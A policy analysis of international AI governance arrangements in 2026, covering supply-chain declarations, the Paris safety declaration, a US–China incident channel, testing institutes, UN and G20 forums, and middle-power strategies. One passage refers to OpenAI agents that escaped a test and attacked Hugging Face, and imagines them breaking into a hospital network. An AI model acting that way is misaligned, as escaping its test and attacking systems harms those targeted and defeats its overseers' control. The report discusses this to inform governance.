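The signatories agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies include software, materials, know-how and manufacturing equipment whose loss could give an adversary a military advantage or economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. These definitions are broad enough to cover a Dutch lithography machine, a Japanese photoresist recipe and a container terminal in Dubai.

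The governments also proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security. But they have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding limits on exports to China, as *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, points out. Each government still decides what its companies may sell.

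Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within days. Before the retreat, European governments had complained about vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and risks to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The Commission had tried to settle the complaint about regulation in June. That complaint had some basis, because the State Department had used Pax Silica that month to gather nearly three dozen countries behind a separate declaration favouring pro-growth policy over strict AI rules.

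The San Francisco Declaration does not name China, but the Chinese government took it as hostile. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that governments should not draw ideological lines in AI or form closed groups. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". The description is fair, since the group admits members by invitation, but China's AI dialogue with the United States is even more exclusive.

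### The Paris Declaration

Six days before the San Francisco signing, a different set of nine governments signed the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, which the French presidency (Élysée) published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Japan and Britain signed both texts. The other Paris signatories were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone.

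Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but the American government did not. The list that Government.nl published does not include Google, Meta or any Chinese developer.

The Paris text deals with dangerous models rather than supply chains, and it is more specific than either Pax Silica declaration. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of testing tools. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers.

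However, companies need only meet safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so they face few demands in countries with weak standards. The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents, but they set no deadlines and leave open whether a new cooperation mechanism would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text is too weak. The shutdown promise may still be useful, because a journalist or regulator can ask a company whether the switch exists.

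### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Neither November declaration includes both the United States and China, the countries that train nearly all frontier models. The two governments deal with each other on AI through the dialogue and incident channel they agreed on in September 2026.

Washington calls the subject "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it "artificial intelligence", which would matter if the names reflected a difference in scope. A channel for superintelligence might cover only the most capable models, while one for artificial intelligence might also cover an accident with a drone or a trading program. Neither side has said which incidents qualify.

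If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had instead broken into a Chinese hospital network, its defenders would have seen hundreds of programs attacking from American servers and could not easily have told an escaped experiment from an attack by the American government. Over such a channel, Washington could have told Beijing that a test had gone wrong, which addresses to block, how the agents got in and when the developer would stop them. Beijing could have checked much of this itself, for instance by watching whether the attack stopped at the stated time.

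Washington could not easily send the same message to a forum of 193 states. If details of how the agents got in leaked, they would help other attackers, and diplomats would need time to agree on a response. Two governments can exchange secrets that each would refuse to publish. They can also admit a mistake privately, which is less embarrassing than admitting it in public.

The Cold War provides some evidence that this can work. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. Washington and Moscow opened a direct teletype link the next year and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, partly to explain the movements of American forces. In 1972 they added an agreement on incidents at sea, with specific signals for ships, a ban on simulated attacks and regular meetings between the two navies. The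 1972 agreement is the better model for AI because it set out in advance what officers should do, whereas a direct link by itself leaves them to decide during a crisis whether an event warrants a message.

The record of communication between Washington and Beijing is less encouraging. China suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The dispute over chips, which Trump and Xi left unresolved in Shenzhen, could close an AI channel in the same way just when both sides needed it.

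An AI channel is also harder to use than the naval agreement, because a government may not know that a private laboratory has lost control of a model, whereas a captain knows when two ships have collided. The government can warn the other side only if its developers report incidents quickly. Even then, it may hesitate because an honest report reveals what an unreleased model can do.

Third countries benefit from the channel because a war between the two powers that began with a misunderstanding would hurt everyone. But they have no right to a warning. If the escaped agents had passed through a data centre in Malaysia on their way to the hospital, officials in Kuala Lumpur might learn of it only from the news. Third countries also have no say in what counts as an incident. The two powers could sensibly limit the channel to dangers that might lead to war between them, and leave out incidents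 such as a model disrupting mobile payments across East Africa.

Not taking part could become a bigger disadvantage if the two governments carry out their plan to share testing methods. A test that both used would be a strong candidate for the world standard, since it would already cover nearly all frontier developers. Japan or India could still propose changes, but companies would have little reason to run a second test for a smaller market.

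### The network of AI institutes

Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI, and the institutes work together without a treaty. Ten members launched their network in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. India and China were not among them. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

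The institutes mostly exchange methods, so they need no treaty to run the same test, compare results and publish what they learn. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, false statements about documents it was given, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method could affect the results. This is a serious obstacle to mutual recognition, because a regulator in Tokyo cannot rely on a British test if its own version would produce a different result.

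Singapore led a later exercise on whether safeguards work equally well across languages. Nine members, not including the United States, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as privacy and violent crime. People and another AI model judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the AI judge's reliability also varied. An institute that tests only in English could therefore approve a model that is much easier to misuse in another language. A third exercise tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information.

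These exercises improve the tests but do not give the institutes access to closed models. Any institute can download an open-weight model, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra before release. Britain's institute nearly lost that cooperation in September 2026 at the White House's request, and no agreement between the institutes obliged the White House to change its position.

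The Paris signatories want the network to make its methods and results easier to compare and to make them available to more countries. Publishing the tests would help even governments outside the network. For example, a ministry in Sierra Leone could run them on an open-weight model before using it in clinics.

### Who is bound and who sets the agenda

None of these arrangements gives one government a way to penalize another for breaking a promise. They differ more in who leads them.

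| | Governments | Main commitment | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pax Silica** | 24 signatories by June 2026, including the EU | To cooperate on AI supply chains | United States |
| **San Francisco Declaration** | 10 at signing | To identify and protect sensitive technology and infrastructure | United States |
| **Paris Declaration** | 9, plus 9 companies | To develop common evaluations and share information on incidents | France hosted the signing |
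| **US–China dialogue and channel** | 2 | To talk regularly and communicate about incidents | Both |
| **Network of AI institutes** | 10 founding members | To compare and improve tests | Varies by exercise |

A small group of governments can bind companies by writing their agreements into national law. In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on exports of chipmaking equipment to China. They never published a text, but within months Japan and the Netherlands introduced licensing rules that exporters are legally required to follow. This understanding has changed more behaviour than any of the five arrangements in the table. Three governments were enough because their companies made most of the advanced machines.

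The San Francisco working groups could lead to something similar. If they produced a list of sensitive technologies and each government copied it into its export rules, the declaration would start to bind companies without any change to its text. European governments therefore had good reason to worry about the declaration's definitions, even though nobody can enforce the document itself.

The Europeans have had limited success in changing Pax Silica. Washington refused to negotiate in March, and in November it went ahead with ten signatories while the Europeans were still raising concerns. The State Department's account of the declaration still uses "Super Intelligence", the term they had objected to. The assurances about regulatory autonomy protect the EU's right to keep its own rules but give it no influence over the group's rules. So far the EU has not had enough influence in the negotiation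 to count as a pole, although Washington would find it much harder to ignore a Dutch refusal to cooperate on ASML's machines.

Smaller states have had more influence in the network of institutes, where a member can shape the agenda by doing the work. Singapore has no frontier developer and fewer people than London, but it had the staff to lead a joint testing exercise and so helped make language an early subject of the tests. It can influence how models are tested, but it cannot make a developer fix a safeguard that fails in Malay.

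## Summits, the United Nations and other wide forums

Few states have the staff to lead a joint testing exercise, as Singapore did, but many can join a wide forum by sending a delegation or adding their name to a text. More than 160 governments have done so since 2023. The agreements these forums have produced so far are all voluntary, except for a binding Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights.

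| | Members | How it decides | Output | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI summits** | Whoever the host invites | The host drafts a text, and each government accepts or declines it | Voluntary declarations | The next host sets the agenda |
| **Council of Europe convention** | States that ratify it | Each state decides whether to be bound | Binding treaty | Parties report to a regular conference |
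| **UN scientific panel** | 40 experts | The General Assembly appoints them by majority vote | Annual report | Next report in time for May 2027 |
| **UN Global Dialogue** | Open to all 193 UN members | Two co-chairs summarise the discussion | Summary | New York, 3–4 May 2027 |
| **G20** | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Non-binding declarations | Leaders' summit in Miami, December 2026 |
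| **World AI Cooperation Organisation** | 29 founding signatories | Untested | Training places and cooperation centres, so far only promised | First work programme |

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in signing a declaration that frontier models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They also backed a scientific report on the risks, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

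At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out at what point a model's risks would become severe without safeguards, and aimed to do so before the next summit. China attended but did not sign.

The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, turned to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and its statement set no such thresholds. Fifty-eight countries endorsed it, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. Nawar, in *Global AI governance at a crossroads*, reports that both countries thought the text lacked "operational clarity" and paid too little attention to national security.

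Published counts of endorsers of the declaration from the February 2026 New Delhi summit differ because governments kept joining after the summit ended. Nawar counts 86 countries, and Fortune (2026) gives 88 countries and international organisations. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then brought the total to 91. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency for agricultural development.

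| Summit | Countries endorsing, besides the EU | United States | China | Firmest commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, 2023** | 28 | Yes | Yes | To support shared research on frontier risks |
| **Seoul, 2024** (ministers' statement) | 27 | Yes | No | To identify thresholds for severe risk |
| **Paris, 2025** | 58 | No | Yes | To cooperate on access, sustainability and AI's effects on work |
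| **New Delhi, 2026** | 90 | Yes | Yes | To keep working together on voluntary projects |

The New Delhi Declaration does not commit its signatories to any action. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about two pages, and its signatories mostly "take note of" projects, such as a charter on wider access to AI resources and a collection of successful uses of AI that others can copy. Tamarovich, who studies AI policy at HSE University in Moscow, points out that the declaration provides no funding and no mechanism for sharing computing power.

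### Whether more members made the texts weaker

The number of countries signing the summit texts more than tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi, while specific commitments on frontier models disappeared. Hosts may have weakened the texts to attract more signatures, but other changes over the same period, including the change of American president, could also explain the loss.

The Bletchley and Seoul declarations had almost the same number of signatories, so size cannot explain why the Seoul text was more specific. It may have been more specific because China did not sign it, or because governments had worked on the subject for six more months. Size also cannot explain why the United States signed in 2024 and refused in 2025, since the Trump administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit.

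The drafting history of the New Delhi text tests this more directly. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft dated 10 February, nine days before the declaration, and leaves the number of countries blank. The final version differs only in small corrections and the list of endorsers, so governments that joined in the last days or afterwards did not weaken the text. The February draft is marked "revised", however, and drafters may have softened an earlier version because they expected objections.

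If the hosts weakened the New Delhi text to win signatures, they probably had the United States in mind. Nawar argues that Washington accepted the text because it was voluntary, whereas it had seen the Paris text as a threat to its freedom of action. This fits what American officials said in India, where the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright. A host that wants the United States to sign has to write an undemanding text, however many countries it invites.

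The later texts also look more diluted than they are because the subject changed. India wanted a summit about access and development, which many of the new endorsers cared about more than catastrophic risk. A declaration about affordable computing power has a different aim from one about dangerous models, so it should not be read as a weaker version of the same thing. It is still weak by its own standard, because it did not provide any computing power.

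### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. Its members negotiated a convention on AI with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, and Japan and Canada followed in February 2025. China and India did not take part in the talks.

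Parties to the convention must ensure that public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, if a welfare office used a model to refuse someone a benefit, that person should be able to find out enough about the decision to challenge it. Parties do not have to apply the convention to national security activities, and it does not cover national defence.

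For other private companies, each party can choose between applying the convention's duties and taking "other appropriate measures". This choice was a compromise between American negotiators, who wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies unless a state decided otherwise, and the EU, which wanted it to cover companies too. This compromise is clearer evidence of dilution than anything in the summit declarations, and again the pressure came more from one powerful participant than from the number of states negotiating.

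A signature alone does not bind a state to the convention's duties. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It had not taken effect by the end of 2025. The convention provides for no fines. Parties report on what they have done, and a conference of the parties discusses the results. The EU's AI Act already puts stricter duties on companies in Europe, so the convention would make more difference in countries without such a law.

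### How the UN chose its scientific panel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution that created both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses the evidence, and governments discuss it in the Dialogue.

The UN invited applications for the panel and received about 2,600, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. The Secretary-General then proposed 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. No more than two members can share a nationality or employer, so the panel must include at least twenty nationalities. Tech Policy Press warns that this rule may exclude some of the best experts. This is a real drawback, given the American lead in researchers, but a panel of mostly American scientists would have struggled to persuade other governments that it was independent.

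The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires the panel to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel chose Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

Appointments like this one usually pass without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded one. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China and Russia. The margin somewhat exaggerates the support, because 72 of the 193 members did not vote.

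The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine supported the panel but objected that the Russian nominee's links with a state-owned bank created a conflict of interest. Britain voted in favour and asked the panel's members to publish their rules for writing reports and handling disagreements.

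The General Assembly's 193 member states decide by majority, so the United States could not stop the scientific panel. But losing the vote did the United States very little harm, because the panel cannot demand documents from OpenAI or any other developer. It depends on published research and on what companies choose to disclose.

The panel's first report, in July 2026, warned that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. Tanner and colleagues also cite its finding that the length of software tasks AI agents can do doubles every four to seven months, while methods for controlling the agents lag behind. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. This makes the report easier for rival governments to accept, but leaves them to decide how to respond.

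### The Geneva meeting

All 193 UN members could attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July 2026, and 163 countries sent delegations (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). More than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, campaign groups and other organisations also took part (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The Dialogue's mandate excludes military uses of AI (Digital Watch, *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*).

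Governments did not negotiate a text in Geneva. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of where they thought views were converging. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas:

- AI could greatly help development if countries build their own capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine who benefits, so poorer countries need investment and technology.
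- Developers and governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed a more demanding list of priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency (IISD). Capacity is prominent in the co-chairs' summary, but the summary's four areas do not include red lines, meaning uses or abilities of AI that nobody should allow. Governments had ranked capacity-building first before the meeting, so the summary reflects what most of them wanted. It also omits the subject on which the United States and China would have had to accept limits.

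The Geneva meeting may still lead to practical help. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that Guterres proposed a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing, and that more than 20 states have nominated centres for a UN-supported training network. A ministry in Sierra Leone would gain more from a few hundred subsidised processors than from another point of agreement between governments. But the fund needs donors, and the United States, which has the most computing power, opposes the UN's role in AI.

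### How the United States and China behaved

The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office to the Geneva meeting, and the adviser spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The United States neither boycotted the meeting nor tried to lead it. Two weeks earlier, Jacob Helberg had described the administration's preferred approach at the Pax Silica summit in Washington. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports his contrast between "digital sovereignty", which he describes as trying to control every layer of the technology at home, and "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs through partnerships among free-market economies.

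China's ambassador, Jia Guide, took nearly the opposite position in Geneva. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reports that Jia wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. He also defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides. This was an effective appeal to governments that had just seen Washington withdraw Anthropic's models. Beijing also gives up nothing by taking this position, because the UN Dialogue cannot restrict Chinese developers either.

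The United States and China were closer at the UN in 2024. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI in March of that year and a Chinese one on capacity-building in July, both without a vote. The American government's view of the UN had changed by 2026, although the membership was the same.

### The G20 in 2026

The G20 is much smaller than the UN, but its members include the United States, China, the EU, Japan and India. They decide by consensus, so each can block a text. The United States holds the presidency in 2026, so it also sets the agenda and sends the invitations. In late 2025 it announced that it would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the 2026 meetings.

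At a two-day G20 meeting that opened in North Carolina on 1 September, the United States urged members not to create new institutions to oversee AI. Lutnick and Kratsios hosted the meeting, which Sam Altman and the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, attended in person and Elon Musk joined by video. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that Canada planned to argue for more attention to public trust and safety. Stan observes that the United States wanted to prevent others from setting up bodies that could write rules, and was not proposing any rules of its own.

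G20 leaders created such a body in 2009, after the financial crisis, when they set up the Financial Stability Board to coordinate the oversight of banks and markets. In the same week as the North Carolina meeting, the board's chair warned G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. A ban on new bodies would leave the board in place, so AI oversight might develop sector by sector within existing organisations.

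The September talks reportedly ended with China and the other parties agreeing on principles for AI. If so, China's consent is not very surprising. It has a domestic system for controlling its AI companies and, like the United States, would not want foreign inspectors in its laboratories. Principles that leave oversight to national governments suit both countries, but are much less useful to a state that has no domestic developers to oversee.

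G20 leaders had not yet met in Miami by 5 December. The G20 decides by consensus, which limits what the United States can get there. The United States can stop the group from founding an AI agency, but Canada or the EU can block a sentence condemning such agencies in general. The consensus rule has also failed before, when most of the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025 while the United States boycotted the summit. Anything the leaders agree on in Miami will have no legal force, though ministries that oppose regulation could quote it at home.

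### China's World AI Cooperation Organisation

In October 2023 China's President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles about sovereignty, safety and equal access. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), a few days after the Trump administration published its AI action plan. China has also promoted its ideas in BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, two groups of states in which it already has a leading role (The Next Web (2026)).

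Guterres attended the signing of WAICO's founding agreement in July 2026. The organisation will be based in Shanghai. The day after the signing, Xi promised 5,000 AI training places over five years for people from developing countries, and cooperation centres with the African Union and ASEAN, a group of Southeast Asian states.

WAICO can fairly claim to widen participation. Ten of its 29 founders are African, compared with 12 of the 90 countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Experts at a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that WAICO had few African participants, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. WAICO's programme also matches what governments said before Geneva that they wanted. As Graylin notes, training and access to computing are close to what Guterres's proposed fund would provide, so WAICO and the fund could work together.

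The promised help is modest so far. Five thousand places over five years is a thousand a year, or about 36 for each of the other 28 founders if they received them all. The same experts thought Chinese developers had helped other countries more by publishing open-weight models than Chinese diplomats had through their commitments.

Critics think China wants to set standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding. China chose the seat, proposed the programme and is the only founder with frontier developers. Officials trained on Chinese systems may well buy them later, which would increase China's influence even if the training were excellent. American cloud companies benefit in the same way when they train programmers in India.

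China could also cut off countries that depend on its AI, just as the United States could. Graylin cites reports by Reuters and the Financial Times in July that Chinese authorities were considering export controls on advanced AI models, though Chinese laboratories said nobody had pressed them to stop publishing weights. WAICO's founders would have a much stronger reason to trust it if China gave them a right to its models that China could not withdraw on its own.

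Graylin concludes that WAICO's critics are right about China's intentions and its defenders are right about what the organisation would do, and recommends that other countries join as observers instead of boycotting it. That seems reasonable, since observers can see whether other members ever change a Chinese proposal. WAICO's first budget and first disputed decision will provide better evidence.

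Washington may make such hedging harder. In August, the State Department prepared a letter telling countries that had signed its June statement on AI opportunity to choose between the American coalition and Beijing's framework, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026). Kazakhstan shows why Washington might want countries to choose. It joined the American-led Pax Silica in June and was reportedly among the founders of the Chinese-led WAICO three weeks later. Belonging to both makes sense for a country that exports rare metals and wants computing power, and it has more bargaining power with each side while the other's offer is still open.

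### Who takes part in what

In 2024, the UN's advisory body on AI counted how many countries took part in seven prominent initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's principles, the Council of Europe talks and the Bletchley and Seoul texts. Only the seven members of the G7 took part in all seven, and 118 countries took part in none.

The Geneva meeting broadened participation considerably. Only 75 UN members had belonged to any of the seven initiatives, so at least about 88 of the 163 delegations must have come from countries that had belonged to none. Participation is still uneven in forums that governments must choose to join. All 27 EU members endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and they account for 30% of the countries that endorsed it. Only 12 of Africa's 54 states did, and Nigeria and South Africa were not among them.

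The five large powers overlap in some places and not in others:

| | United States | China | EU | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New Delhi Declaration** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Hiroshima Friends Group** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Council of Europe convention** | Signed | No | Signed | Signed | No |
| **Pax Silica** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Paris Declaration, November 2026** | No | No | Three member states | Yes | No |
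| **WAICO** | No | Yes | No | No | Not among reported founders |

Japan belongs to more of these arrangements than the United States does, and China belongs to the fewest. Membership indicates which other governments each is willing to associate with publicly, not how much influence it has. The only text in the table that all five accepted is the one that requires the least of them.

Attendance figures also leave out companies, which increasingly take part alongside governments. In July 2026 the UN's telecommunications agency launched a commission of about 44 members, including the leaders of Rwanda, Namibia and Togo and the heads of Nvidia and Amazon. The commission cannot make rules, but it gives Togo's president a chance to ask the head of Nvidia for chips, an opportunity that no General Assembly vote would provide.

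## How middle powers could gain bargaining power

Bargaining power depends on how well each side would manage without a deal. Togo's president may get to ask the head of Nvidia for chips, but Togo has nothing to withhold if Nvidia refuses. A middle power can improve its position by supplying something others need or by needing less from them.

### Six routes

A country with a chokepoint supplies something others need. Chatham House, a London think tank, calls this specialising and gives ASML and TSMC as examples. It advises governments to look for niches in their existing industries, concentrate investment on one or two, and block foreign takeovers of strategic companies. It regards Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind as a major strategic loss for Britain. It is hard to predict which niches will matter, though. TSMC opened in 1987, decades before anyone trained a large language model on its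 chips.

Sovereign AI models make a country less dependent on others. In June 2026, 21 national projects were training models below the frontier from scratch, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026). A tax office that runs such a model can keep working if a foreign provider cuts off access. CNAS objects that a national data centre only replaces dependence on American clouds with dependence on other American technology, such as chips. That exchange still makes the country less vulnerable, because Washington can close a cloud account in a day but cannot take back installed chips.

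Pooling money and computing power lets several governments build what none could afford alone, from a shared data centre to a frontier developer.

Adopting AI quickly can give a middle power more bargaining power, but only if it can switch suppliers. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. A country that does this well gets richer and becomes a more valuable customer, but it also has more to lose if its only supplier cuts it off.

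Keeping several suppliers makes switching possible. ORF Middle East (2026) recommends that governments plan their exit from a model before they adopt it. In practice, a ministry would require software that works with more than one model, set aside money for switching, and negotiate with an alternative supplier in advance. This takes skilled staff. Chatham House also warns that buying from American, Chinese and European companies at once may make all three sides suspicious.

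A middle power can gain influence as a broker by being useful to rival blocs. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that because nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, governments rely on audits and certificates, which gives influence to the providers they trust. Singapore writes audit frameworks that companies from either bloc can use. India used its 2023 G20 presidency to bring development into talks about AI. South Korea puts off choosing sides, and when the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China, Seoul won waivers for Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories there.

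Those waivers also show how fragile a broker's position can be. Washington withdrew them in August 2025 and later replaced them with yearly approvals. Singapore was also subject to the American chip licences of November 2026, despite its standing as a trusted neutral.

### Four futures in the Carnegie framework

The best route to bargaining power depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) describes the possibilities in terms of the speed of frontier progress and the "frontier premium", which is how far the best systems outperform open-source models and other cheap substitutes.

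| World | Progress | Gap | What would help a middle power most |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chokepoint World** | Fast | Large | Supplying something the United States cannot do without |
| **Transform or Die** | Fast | Small | Reorganising firms and public services quickly |
| **Tiered Access** | Slow | Large | Negotiating a place in a high tier of access |
| **Adopt for Advantage** | Slow | Small | Using cheap models well in existing industries |

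In the Chokepoint World scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy. Developers block distillation and protect their methods, American export controls hold, and the gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly. Washington then has both a reason and the means to restrict the best models. Allies may win access for their government agencies, but the public gets weaker models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise some middle powers to find a position in the supply chain, or some other interdependence, that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

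The positions of the other three worlds in the table, and the advice for them, are inferences from their names and the two variables. If progress is fast but cheap alternatives are nearly as good as the best models, no supplier can deprive a country of useful AI. The danger is adopting it too slowly, since a steelmaker that takes three years to reorganise will lose customers to one that takes a year. If progress is slow and the gap between the best models and the alternatives is large, losing access still does harm, but governments have time to negotiate or catch up. If progress is slow and the gap is small, AI resembles an ordinary commodity, and a country can buy the cheapest model and spend the savings on putting it to use.

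Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge that the two variables are not fully independent. One reason is that the same lag in months leaves a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. Suppose cheap models trail the best ones by four months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the cheap models can do tasks only half as long as the best ones can. If it doubles once a year, they can do tasks about 80% as long.

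With the UN panel's doubling time of four to seven months and a four-month lag, cheap models would be able to complete tasks half to two-thirds as long as those the best models can complete. That puts the world on the fast side of the framework, and the gap could become large if developers managed to stop distillation.

The case for chokepoints under this uncertainty is that they are valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI poses the greatest risks to middle powers. The other routes are less dependable. A national model is of limited use if it is far behind the frontier, and less necessary if anyone can download one nearly as good. Fast adoption helps only while access lasts.

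The paper's historical examples, Taiwan's investment in chips in the early 1980s and China's in electric vehicles in the 2010s, are less convincing because both are successes. But Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in 1982 to build computers for AI, gave the country no lasting lead. A country that already has a chokepoint should clearly protect it, but creating one is a risky investment. The paper also recommends keeping options open and gathering information, which cost less.

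### How much independence to aim for

*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from Brookings, another Washington think tank, puts more weight on shared capacity. It proposes "modular sovereignty", in which Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool large training runs, computing power and testing while each kept control of its own applications. The aim is to have enough alternatives that relying on one supplier does not lead to political subordination.

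Brookings sees the best opening for middle powers in AI for physical and industrial systems, such as power grids, railways and hospitals. American companies are less entrenched there, but China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. A coalition could not beat Chinese suppliers on price, but it might win contracts where regulators refuse to let a Chinese company control a critical system.

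Public purchasing could provide much of the demand. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year, so committing 0.5% of that to coalition suppliers would guarantee them €10 billion in annual sales. This would redirect existing spending, though trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers.

Chatham House is more open to each country choosing how much to depend on others. It describes four options: specialise, align with a superpower, share resources with other middle powers, or hedge among suppliers. The United Arab Emirates aligned with the United States and used its money and energy to obtain data centres and access to advanced models. Japan hedges by combining American chips and cloud services with Japanese models. Chatham House accepts that no option guarantees full sovereignty.

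In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, written for Cambridge's Bennett School, Liu (2026) argues for coalitions built on complementary strengths. Liu's example is optical parts for AI chips, where a French company specialises in the base material, an Israeli one in wafers, and American and Swedish ones in lasers. Each needs the others, so none can easily dominate. Liu hopes that spreading leverage this evenly will also deter coercion by a superpower. It seems more likely to prevent coercion among the members than coercion by Washington, which could still withhold an AI model that none of them makes.

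These proposals all face the difficult question of whether to seek security through closer ties with the United States. The research group Forethought argues that the United States needs allies to beat China, so those allies should help in return for continued access to frontier AI. The economist Cristina Caffarra disagrees, warning in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that tying European industry to American laboratories would lead to further capture. Membership in Pax Silica protected nobody from the June cut-off, which supports her doubts. An enforceable contract for access would be a better test of Forethought's plan, but no ally has obtained one from Washington.

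### The price of a joint frontier developer

After the June cut-off, Carnegie fellow Anton Leicht estimated in *The Moonshot* (2026) that full independence would cost a coalition of democracies about $500 billion over four years, the amount needed to build a developer able to reach the frontier.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips, with data centres | $275–300 billion |
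| Payments to households, industries and regions to limit political opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Computing power until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| American coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |
| **Total** | **$486–511 billion** |

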